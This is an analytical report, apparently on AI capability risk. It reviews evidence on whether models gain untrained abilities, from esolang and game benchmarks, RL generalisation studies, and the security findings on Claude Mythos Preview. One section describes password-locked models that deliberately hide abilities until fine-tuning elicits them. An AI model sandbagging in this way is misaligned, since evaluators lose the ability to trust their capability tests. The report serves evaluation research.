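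This explanation fits Befunge-98 less well. The supplied code was a Python simulator for running Befunge-98 programs, rather than a set of functions for generating them. The agents could already run Befunge-98 programs, so it is not obvious why GPT-5.4 mini went from 15 solved problems to 64. Perhaps the agent could find mistakes more easily with a simulator it could read and modify.

Haiku 4.5 gained almost nothing from the code, and more trial runs did not help it either. As the researchers raised the limit on runs per problem from three to unlimited, Opus 4.6 improved but Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom. Repeated attempts help only if each one has some chance of success or if the agent learns from the failures.

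The results for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini may matter most for assessing risk. Both models seemed almost incapable of writing Brainfuck when tested alone, but a few files from a stronger agent were enough to change that, with no update to their weights. An evaluator who tests a model only with tools it builds itself could badly underestimate what it will do once other people share their tools.

### An untrained ability, or a familiar one in disguise?

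One reading of GPT-5.4's success is that it contradicts the limit premise. GPT-5.4 solved 319 of 320 problems in four languages that developers had little commercial reason to train it on. Sharma and colleagues designed the hidden tests so that agents could not see the answers, and the agents chose their own methods. The 24,500-character program that Opus 4.6 wrote to add two integers is also unlikely to match anything in its training data.

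The other reading is that the agents avoided the unfamiliar part. The problems were standard exercises, the generators were in some of the most common programming languages, and writing a program that writes another program is an old technique used by every compiler. A guide of a page or two contained almost everything the agent needed to know about Brainfuck. When GPT-5.4 had to write Brainfuck directly, it failed on most of the problems.

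The second reading is probably the better description of how the agents succeeded, but it does not support the strong form of the limit premise. On this reading, a model can still combine familiar skills with a short manual to produce something it was never trained to produce. The reading also suggests that removing every Brainfuck program from the training data might have made little difference, as long as the agent still knew Python and had the guide. It does predict that agents will struggle when they can't translate a task into familiar terms, or when nobody gives them the rules.

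The assumption that the models never saw these languages in training is also weak. Sharma and colleagues do not claim this, and they cannot check it for closed models. In one large collection of public code, they found roughly 100 Brainfuck files and one Shakespeare file for every 10 million Python files. That makes Brainfuck about 300 times rarer than the GitHub tags suggest, so how rare it appears depends on the measure. A training set with billions of files could contain thousands of Brainfuck programs, and perhaps some generators.

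We also can't tell from the first study how much of the failure came from rarity, because the languages are difficult by design. Sharma and Chopra argue that difficulty alone is an unlikely cause, since AI systems have done well on olympiad mathematics and open research problems. But success at a different kind of hard task is weak evidence of how hard it is to keep track of hundreds of unnamed memory cells. Sharma and Chopra accept that a proper test would need to use an invented language and vary the amount of training data while keeping the difficulty the same.

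### Ordinary languages with almost no data

Tests in new languages intended for everyday use come closer to separating the effect of rarity from that of difficulty. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, chose Gleam and MoonBit, which resemble mainstream languages but are very recent. Before March 2024, GitHub had 560 Gleam projects and seven MoonBit projects. The researchers translated three sets of programming problems into both languages and tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and two Qwen models, all old by 2026 standards.

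On the hardest set, the models solved 59% to 89% of problems in Python and Java on the first attempt. They solved 27% to 84% in five less common languages, such as Lua and Haskell, and at most about 1% in Gleam and MoonBit. Since nobody designed Gleam and MoonBit to be difficult, these results are better evidence than those from EsoLang-Bench that a lack of training data can cause near-total failure.

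Performance did not depend only on the amount of data. GitHub has about half as many projects in Lua as in R, yet the models did better in Lua in 11 of 12 comparisons, perhaps because it looks more like Python. Similarity to more familiar languages also explains some of the successes in MoonBit. For example, one easy problem was to compute the volume of a cube, and the correct line of code is the same in MoonBit as in Java.

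Most failures in Gleam and MoonBit were syntax errors, which break the language's grammar. Even for GPT-4o, the best of the four models on these languages, syntax errors accounted for about two-thirds of the failures. A compiler can detect these errors, but the models had no chance to read its messages and try again. The 1% result therefore reflects a single attempt without a manual or tools. This test was even narrower than GPT-5.4's single attempt at Brainfuck, which included a language guide. An agent with a compiler might do much better, but these experiments did not test one.

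Giagnorio and colleagues also found that putting five similar Gleam functions in the prompt raised GPT-4o's score on HumanEval from 7.6% to 15.5%. Examples worked slightly better than extracts from the official documentation, with higher scores in 15 of 24 comparisons across the two languages.

Further pretraining helped most, bringing two Qwen models to about 15% on the hardest set. The researchers trained them on all the suitable code and documentation they could find, about 28 million tokens for Gleam and 14 million for MoonBit. They had to use base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions, because further pretraining can damage that ability.

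To restore it, they used a trick that needs no further training. For each weight,

new weight = weight after learning the language + (instruction model's weight − base model's weight)

The part in brackets is the change from the developer's own instruction training. If a weight was 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 after training on Gleam and 0.46 in the instruction model, the new weight is 0.53 + (0.46 − 0.50) = 0.49. With this method the models solved more than 25% of the hardest problems, which is still below the lowest score in any of the less common languages on the same problems. A company with a private language could use the same method cheaply.

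### A human language from one book

An earlier experiment with a human language also raises the question of whether models learn from rules or examples. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues tested how well models could translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. The prompts contained a linguist's grammar of the language, a word list and some translated sentences.

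The researchers scored translations by how closely their short sequences of letters matched those in a reference translation. The best model scores were 44.7 out of 100 for translation into English and 45.8 for translation into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the book's explanations from its example sentences and found that almost all of the improvement came from the examples. This suggests that the models had not studied the grammar as a student would. Fine-tuning an ordinary translation model could also produce comparable results.

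The models still translated a language that was almost entirely missing from their training, but given this criticism, they seem to have done so by matching examples rather than by applying rules. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may make better use of explanations. GPT-5.4's generators had to follow the rules of Brainfuck exactly, and it could not have worked out how to handle every combination of signs and digits from a few sample programs.

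### Games without instructions

The programming agents had a guide to the rules and a clear description of each task. Someone trying to get past an unfamiliar security measure may have neither and have to learn how it works from its responses. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, is closer to that situation because its 135 hand-made games come without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, work out the goal, and apply what it has learned to later levels, which can add new rules. At least two people without special training have solved each game.

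When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. Soon afterwards, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded attempts to find out why two newer models had also scored below 1%. Other AI agents searched the recordings for patterns, and people then checked the findings.

The models often noticed what an action did but failed to work out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 found that one action rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never worked out that it should turn the container the right way before dipping it. Both models also mistook new games for old ones, including Tetris, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 played a game about key combinations as if it were Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to destroy bricks. Training on older games did harm here, because the models wasted moves following the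 rules of the wrong game.

Models sometimes completed a level without understanding it. In another game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that clicking teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but the model kept clicking on the targets. It scored 2.04% for the game, so a score close to zero can include a completed level.

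Scores rose quickly over the following months. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026 with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's actions back to the game. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize describes this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

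Like the coding agents faced with Brainfuck, Astra turned an unfamiliar problem into a notation it could reason with. It wrote down a game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them.

### What the 99.9% measures

News coverage also reported a much higher figure, 99.9%, which Astra achieved on the same day with a different harness, the Provider Adapter. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

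Memory matters in these games because the player has to learn from experiments. A model that remembers pressing a button, but not why it did so or what it concluded, may have to repeat the experiment. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a large effect from retaining reasoning and shortening long conversations with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With these settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness.

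TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% using the Provider Adapter, even with reasoning effort set to none. This was 34 points higher than its score on the standard harness at maximum effort. When Astra found a solution with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and was about 3.7 times as fast.

On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, and these are the right figures for comparing the models. Many news reports, including one by TNW, instead compared Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% that Astra scored with memory features. The 99.9% is more relevant to what a user could achieve with Astra, because users can have the same features. The model still has to discover the rules of a game, since the memory features don't provide them.

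We can't tell from either score whether Astra was trained on similar games. The foundation keeps the games it uses for official scores separate from the public ones, so those exact games were probably not in the training data. But anyone can play the public games, and people and AI systems have played them more than a million times. A developer could train a model on the public games, or create thousands of new games of the same kind and reward the model for solving them. OpenAI has not published Astra's training data, so outsiders can't rule out that it did either.

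If Astra had such practice, its score would not show success without targeted training. It would still be evidence that a model does not need examples of each particular task, because the official games have their own rules and Astra had to work them out while playing. The games are short and allow few actions, so a high score is weaker evidence about how Astra would perform on a real computer system, which has far more possible actions and may lock out a user who experiments too freely.

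## What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning carry over to other tasks

If OpenAI did train Astra on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, Astra's score would depend partly on how much practice on some tasks carries over to others. Some researchers think such post-training can give a model new abilities. Others think that reinforcement learning, at least, only makes a model use what it learned in pretraining more reliably. If they are right, anything a model can do after reinforcement learning is something it could already do before, even if only rarely.

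### How rewards change a model

Many of the studies in this dispute use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, often 8 or 16.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary.
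4. It changes the weights to make answers with a positive result more probable and those with a negative result less probable.

If one answer in eight is right, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answer a score of +2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts would produce a right answer in about one in 1,250 groups of eight.

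Reinforcement learning can only reward text that the model wrote itself, but the model changes during training, so later attempts can include things it would almost never have written at the start. Suppose a solution needs three independent tricks, and the model uses each of them 1% of the time. It will solve the problem once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems reinforces each trick separately until the model uses it half the time, the model will solve the hard problem once in eight attempts.

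### When the base model catches up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On a mathematics test called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

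Training can raise a model's score on first attempts while lowering its score when it gets many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 10% of attempts. After training, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average chance of solving a problem on the first attempt has risen from 10% to 45%, but its average chance of solving one at least once in 100 attempts has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%.

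With enough attempts, a model can also reach the right answer by bad reasoning. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved in a school mathematics test. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one attempt reached the answer by valid reasoning.

They also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's answers. It was about the same as for the base model's own more typical answers, so they conclude that the trained model's reasoning was already available to the base model. This is weaker evidence, partly because it comes from only two competition problems. Their measure, perplexity, also averages over all the tokens in an answer, so one decisive step that the base model would take only once in 10,000 attempts raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token answer by less than 1%.

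The limit that Yue and colleagues describe does not apply to all post-training. In distillation, developers fine-tune a model on reasoning written by a stronger one. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way did better than its base model at every number of attempts tested. Yue and colleagues accept that it had learned new reasoning patterns from the stronger model.

### Did the trained models learn nothing new?

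A model can solve fewer problems in total after further training and still solve some that it couldn't before. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked which individual problems a model could solve. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but a larger number of others stopped being solvable.

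They blame the losses on overtraining. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256. More training on that problem can't improve the 256-attempt score, but it can make the model's answers less varied. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, average first-attempt accuracy on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

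Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems where all eight of its attempts were wrong. When given 256 attempts per problem, the trained model then scored higher than the base model on difficult tests. Presumably, penalising the wrong answers made the model more likely to try others. Plain GRPO could not do this because it provides no training signal when every attempt at a problem fails.

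*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests another explanation. If developers first fine-tune a model on worked solutions, reinforcement learning may only refine what the model just learned from them. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretraining checkpoint, scores rose with both 1 and 32 attempts. But prior fine-tuning can't fully explain the earlier results, because Yue and colleagues' mathematics models also went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Some of those models lost their lead only after more than 32 attempts, so the newer test may have used too few attempts to detect this.

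Another reply, ProRL (2025), argues that prolonged reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling, according to Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. Such evidence is hard to interpret because researchers usually can't tell whether a seemingly new method was already in the pretraining data.

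### Shortcuts that were not in the data

Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this difficulty by generating all the pretraining data themselves. Their model learned to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time. One rule might replace "ae" with "c" and another "bc" with "a", so the string "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The pretraining data contained many chains of these steps, but no shortcuts such as going directly from "bae" to "a".

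The researchers then rewarded the model only for reducing a string to the correct single letter, in the required format, within 256 tokens. They did not reward any particular step. The ordinary solution to the harder problems was too long to fit, so the model needed shortcuts.

Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After training on only the three easier levels, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It first became better at single steps, then began to merge them into valid shortcuts and reuse these in later problems.

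The model found shortcuts that the researchers knew were absent from its pretraining text. This contradicts the strong reading of the premise that models are limited to what their training data contains. However, the model had been trained with rewards for the same kind of task. The result shows that a model can learn a technique without examples of it, but not that it would have found these shortcuts without practice.

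An alternative method, rejection fine-tuning, was much less effective. The researchers kept only the successful attempts and trained the model to imitate them. Scores rose quickly at first and then levelled off. An attempt can reach the right answer by luck despite an invalid step, and the model then learns to imitate that step too. GRPO also uses the failed attempts, so it can discourage steps that appear more often in wrong answers than in right ones.

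The researchers found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, to simplify logical circuits. After training, it found valid compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before training. Some of its shortcuts also worked on a type of circuit for which training had never required them. But nobody outside the developer can check whether Qwen's pretraining text contained similar simplifications.

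### Putting known skills together

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, asked whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. They first taught a model functions that change strings, for instance by reversing or repeating them. The functions had uninformative names, so the model had to remember what each one did. They then gave it problems where one function's output was another's input.

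According to a 2025 blog summary of the work, reinforcement learning on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. Once the training included some two-function problems, the model also improved on much deeper combinations. It stayed well ahead of the base model on problems with three or more functions, even with many attempts per problem, but the base model caught up on single functions, as in Yue and colleagues' tests.

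Yuan and colleagues report that the skill also transferred to a different task, Countdown, in which the player combines a set of numbers to reach a target. The model had not practiced combining skills in Countdown, but transfer worked only if it already had the basic skills for the task. Training the model on the same data to predict the text of solutions produced none of these effects.

Later studies have found that learning separate skills is often not enough for a model to combine them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model first learned to solve several kinds of algebra problem separately. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems then helped only if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

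*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) gives a likely explanation. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Applying them in that order turns 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. All three models performed each operation almost perfectly on its own, but none solved any of 150 problems that required both, with 64 attempts at each.

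Qu then gave the models 0, 100 or 300 worked examples of combined operations, followed by the same reinforcement learning. The table shows first-attempt accuracy on the combined problems before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | No examples | 100 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6.4% → 45.2% | 75.1% → 98.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 47.6% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 96.0% → 98.9% |
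| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 4.6% → 31.1% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

Qu found that before reinforcement learning began, Gemma had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. Those few successes were apparently enough for reinforcement learning to produce Gemma's result without examples. The other two models never got a reward, so they had nothing to learn from.

Yuan and colleagues and the later papers may therefore disagree because some of the models occasionally succeeded by chance and others never did. Rewarding partial progress can also let a model improve without early success. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model produced the target solution about 0.5% of the time, and all-or-nothing rewards failed to improve it. Partial credit raised its success rate to nearly 50%.

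More attempts do not always solve the problem. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that models trained directly with reinforcement learning stayed below 3% accuracy on chains of four string functions. Models that first practised combining functions reached about 50% or 61%, depending on the set of functions, with half as many training tokens.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown using only reinforcement learning. The models then solved larger problems, including some whose solutions had a structure absent from training, but they remained weak on formulas nested towards the right, such as a − (b ÷ (c − d)).

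### How much prior exposure is enough?

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tried to measure what pretraining must supply. They trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic story problems, which let them control the number of steps in each problem and its setting, such as a zoo or a school. They counted an answer as right only if the intermediate steps were also right.

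In the first experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning improved first-attempt accuracy on these problems but not the share solved within 128 attempts, which matches what Yue and colleagues found. On longer problems, the share solved within 128 attempts rose by up to 42% when the reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve. Training on them also improved results on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost always failed to solve.

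Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning helps most with problems at the "edge of competence", which a model usually fails but sometimes solves. Easier problems leave little room for improvement, and much harder ones produce too few successes to reward.

The second experiment varied how much of the pretraining data used a rare setting. The data included long problems in a common setting but only two-operation problems in the rare one. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. When the rare setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the skill did not transfer to it. At 1%, the skill transferred even to problems with 20 operations.

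I would not apply the 1% figure to other models. If the shares refer to tokens, 1% was about 100 million tokens, far more than Qu's 300 examples. A model trained only on arithmetic stories may also have learned nothing about the words used in a new setting, whereas web text covers both zoos and schools. The more useful finding is that pretraining needed to include only simple examples of the rare setting. The model learned long chains of reasoning in other settings and could apply them in the rare one after practice.

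### From software repair to mathematics

Most of these studies trained and tested models on closely related puzzles. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) tested for broader transfer. It used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a general model from Meta, to repair faults in public software projects. The model received a description of each fault and the relevant files. Its reward was −1 if the format was wrong, and otherwise a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the text of its repair matched the one the programmers had accepted.

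For comparison, they fine-tuned the same original model on worked examples of software repairs, mixed with general coding and conversation data. The table gives scores on tests of skills other than software repair.

| Test | Original model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short functions | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| Using software libraries, from brief instructions | 28.4 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
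| Predicting a program's input | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| Predicting a program's output | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| Mathematics, strict marking | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| Mathematics, lenient marking | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| General knowledge | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

Wei and colleagues describe the result as the emergence of general reasoning skills. However, much of the measured gain in mathematics came from answer formatting. Strict marking required a particular format, which only the model trained with reinforcement learning followed consistently. When the marking also accepted another common format, the gain shrank from 10.5 points to 2.8.

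Scores on the library test did not improve, and general knowledge scores rose only very slightly. The largest gains were in predicting what programs do, which is close to software repair. Fine-tuning improved the prediction of outputs almost as much as reinforcement learning did, so reinforcement learning was not essential for that gain.

Format also matters for the task the model was trained on. When the researchers supplied the right files and allowed one attempt, the original model repaired 5.4% of the faults and the model trained with reinforcement learning repaired 34.8%. But only 12.2% of the original model's answers were in the required format, compared with 95.6% after training. Among correctly formatted answers, the success rate was about 44% before training and 36% after. This suggests that much of the sixfold improvement came from presenting repairs in a usable form. It doesn't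 show that training made the model worse at repairs, because the original model may have managed the format mainly on easier tasks.

Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities? (Huan et al., 2025) compared more than 20 publicly available reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other subjects. Huan and colleagues also trained versions of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. The version trained by reinforcement learning generalised well across subjects, while the fine-tuned version often lost general abilities. Similarly, in SWE-RL, fine-tuning lowered several scores and reinforcement learning lowered none.

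### Harder problems, combined skills and new strategies

*OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics tests, separates three ways a problem can go beyond a model's training. Suppose, for example, that a model has learned to add short lists of numbers one at a time.

- Exploratory generalisation means solving a harder problem of the same kind, such as adding the numbers from 1 to 100.
- Compositional generalisation means combining skills learned separately. A model that has also learned to recognise prime numbers might add up all the primes below 100.
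- Transformative generalisation means finding a different strategy. The numbers from 1 to 100 form 50 pairs that each add up to 101, so the total is 50 × 101 = 5,050.

Reinforcement learning helped noticeably with harder problems of the same kind. It also worked well on individual skills, often raising accuracy above 69%. But in almost all cases, models that had mastered two skills failed when a problem required both. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

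This is evidence for the limit premise in its most relevant form, since a new security technique may need a new strategy. But the later studies show that such failures depend on the training. Training can't reward a better strategy that the model never happens to try, and it does little to change a strategy that already works. Abdulsalam and colleagues' model found shortcuts partly because the 256-token limit made the slow method fail.

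### Facts that no document states

Fine-tuning can also give a model knowledge that no single training document contains. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning because the model combines information that is not in its prompt.

In Connecting the Dots (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the distances between known cities and one identified only by a code number. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, with no distances in the prompt. In another experiment, a model fine-tuned only on inputs and outputs of an unknown function could write a definition of it. The paper reports that this kind of inference was unreliable, particularly for smaller models and more complicated structures.

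This is a problem for data filtering. Removing every document that states a fact may not be enough if the remaining documents imply it.

But models can also miss very simple implications. In The Reversal Curse (2023), Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as who composed a fictional work. A model that had learned to describe a person from their name was no better than chance at giving the name from the description. GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

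The two findings are compatible. Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" makes her name more probable after his, but gives the model no practice at predicting his name from hers. In the city experiment, identifying the unnamed city as Paris made many different distances easier to predict, so training indirectly rewarded the inference. A model can also easily reverse a fact that is in its prompt. A model may therefore infer facts that its training documents don't state, but we can't assume it will infer everything they imply.

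### When a few examples are enough

Further training can also show that an earlier test underestimated a model. Suppose a model fails a task, then succeeds after fine-tuning on a handful of examples. If the examples contained too little information to teach the task, the model must already have had most of the ability, but the first test did not bring it out.

In 2024, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained password-locked models, which answer like a much weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. The researchers therefore knew that the models could do better than their answers without the password suggested. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the full ability, and training on one kind of task could also unlock ability on others. Reinforcement learning often worked too when there were no demonstrations, only a way to check answers.

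These experiments are useful because the researchers knew the right answer in advance. The results are less informative about ordinary failures, because the models had fully learned the skills and then learned to hide them. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable without high-quality demonstrations, for instance when a model's hidden ability exceeds the ability of the people who would write the demonstrations.

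Elicitation is harder to tell from teaching when nobody has deliberately hidden the skill. In Qu's experiment, 100 examples took Gemma from no successes in 9,600 attempts to 54.8% accuracy, before any reinforcement learning. Gemma already knew both operations, so this could be elicitation. But only 22 sequences of two to four operations use both, and 100 random examples could include nearly all of them. The model may have learned the common sequences one by one rather than a general way of combining operations.

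A better test would withhold some sequences from the examples. If the model still handled them, the examples must have brought out or taught something more general than the sequences they contained. Marosi and Antal's chess experiments similarly used shuffled rules to separate what the later training taught the model from what it was already prepared to learn.

Qu's results also show that testing component skills separately can miss a skill that a model uses in combined problems. Some models learned the second operation only through combined problems, in 300 examples. When asked to perform it alone, they were right at most 1% of the time, yet they used it correctly in some complete solutions.

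### Does heavy training on specific tasks mean that skills don't transfer?

AI companies spend heavily on practice material for particular jobs, and some people take this as evidence that skills transfer poorly. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, made this argument in an essay in December 2025. He pointed to companies that build environments in which language models practise using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. People don't have to rehearse every program they might use at work. He argued that this training would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do, and that human-level AI could not be close if they weren't.

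The spending is some evidence that general training alone doesn't make models good enough to sell for these jobs. It is weaker evidence that models with only general training can't do the jobs. Suppose transfer from other tasks lets a model complete each step of a ten-step job 95% of the time. If any mistake ruins the job, the model will finish it about 60% of the time. If practice raises the success rate for each step to 99%, the model will finish the job about 90% of the time. A company would have good reason to pay for that practice even though the model already had most of the ability.

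A company also has more reason to train a model than a person, because it can train the model once and run many copies, whereas it has to teach each new employee to use a program. It may therefore be worth training a model in advance even for tasks it could have worked out on the job.

Patel's comparison with people is stronger when applied to how much practice a model needs. Wei and colleagues' training run used 1,600 steps with 512 attempts each, or about 819,000 attempted repairs, far more than any programmer makes in a career. But GPT-5.4 learned to write working Brainfuck programs in a single session, with a short guide and no change to its weights.

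Spending figures don't show how much of a model's skill at a job depends on practice at that job, but a developer could measure this by leaving one program, such as a spreadsheet, out of the practice environments and comparing the resulting model with one that trained on it. The test would need to include both a first attempt and a longer session with the manual, since a model might do badly on the first and well on the second.

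## Computer security: what deployed models did with and without targeted training

Computer security offers something close to that comparison, although nobody designed it as an experiment. Anthropic says it gave several of its 2026 models no targeted security training and tried to reduce the security skills of another. The company and outside evaluators then measured what these models could do.

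Most of the tests involve two skills. One is finding vulnerabilities, faults that someone could use to make software do things its owners did not intend. The other is building an exploit, a program or input that uses such a fault. Finding vulnerabilities is similar to ordinary debugging, because both require reading code closely and noticing mistakes. Building a working exploit is more specialised.

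### The claim about Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it first gave only to selected partners because of its security skills. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that the company "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities". They attribute the skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing vulnerabilities.

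An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found a set of vulnerabilities in Firefox but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when the researchers repeated the experiment. In another test, they scored the damage a model could do to open-source programs on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 got past the second level only once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth on ten fully updated programs.

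A model can do well on known vulnerabilities by remembering published solutions. Carlini and colleagues therefore also had Mythos Preview look for unreported vulnerabilities (zero-days). Each copy of the model worked without internet access and received a program's source code, tools for running it and a short instruction to find a vulnerability. The researchers report finding thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. At publication, developers had fixed fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities, so outsiders could check very few of them.

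Finding an unreported vulnerability is strong evidence that the model had not seen that vulnerability in training, but weaker evidence that it was doing a new kind of work. The researchers concentrated on memory errors, a type of mistake that programmers have written about for decades. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Mozilla, which develops Firefox, considered the model as good as elite security researchers but said it had not found entirely new classes of vulnerability.

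It is also unclear how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models at finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations reported, and in May 2026 the number was 262% above its 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, so they may have searched more. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The evidence that it was far better than earlier models at building exploits is much stronger.

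Anthropic's claim about training is also narrower than some reports of it. The news summary *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* states that the company didn't train the model on security-related tasks. Anthropic's own sentence doesn't rule out such tasks if they served another purpose. For instance, a large collection of real software fixes would probably include some fixes for security flaws, and a model rewarded for those would get security practice even if nobody intended it.

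### Could direct training explain the jump?

Some outside observers suspect that Anthropic did train Mythos Preview directly on security, using reinforcement learning. They have no inside information, so their case is circumstantial. They point out that security suits this kind of training because there is plenty of public software to practise on and checking whether an attack worked is easier than devising one. Anthropic already had practice environments for coding and tests of security skills, which it could have turned into training material.

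These points show only that Anthropic could have trained the model this way. The observers' better argument is that the gains were uneven, with the largest in security, substantial ones in software repair and smaller ones in most other areas. A larger model usually brings modest gains across many subjects, so an unusually large gain in one suggests targeted training.

A spike can also come from how a test counts success. If an exploit needs many steps and any mistake ruins it, a general improvement in the reliability of each step could look like a sudden new ability.

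Results from the UK's AI Security Institute fit this explanation. The institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish this range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, which is a clear improvement but much less dramatic than going from no complete attacks to three.

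This doesn't show that Anthropic's account is right, since targeted training would also make each step more reliable. The same observers expect that publicly available models could reach similar skill within about a year if developers trained them on security tasks. If they did, that would show that such training is sufficient, but not how Mythos Preview acquired its skills.

### An attempt to hold security skills back

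About a week after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. During training, Anthropic "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's security skills, meaning it tried to lower them without lowering other abilities. Anthropic did not explain in the announcement how it did this. It described Opus 4.7 as notably better than Opus 4.6 at advanced software engineering.

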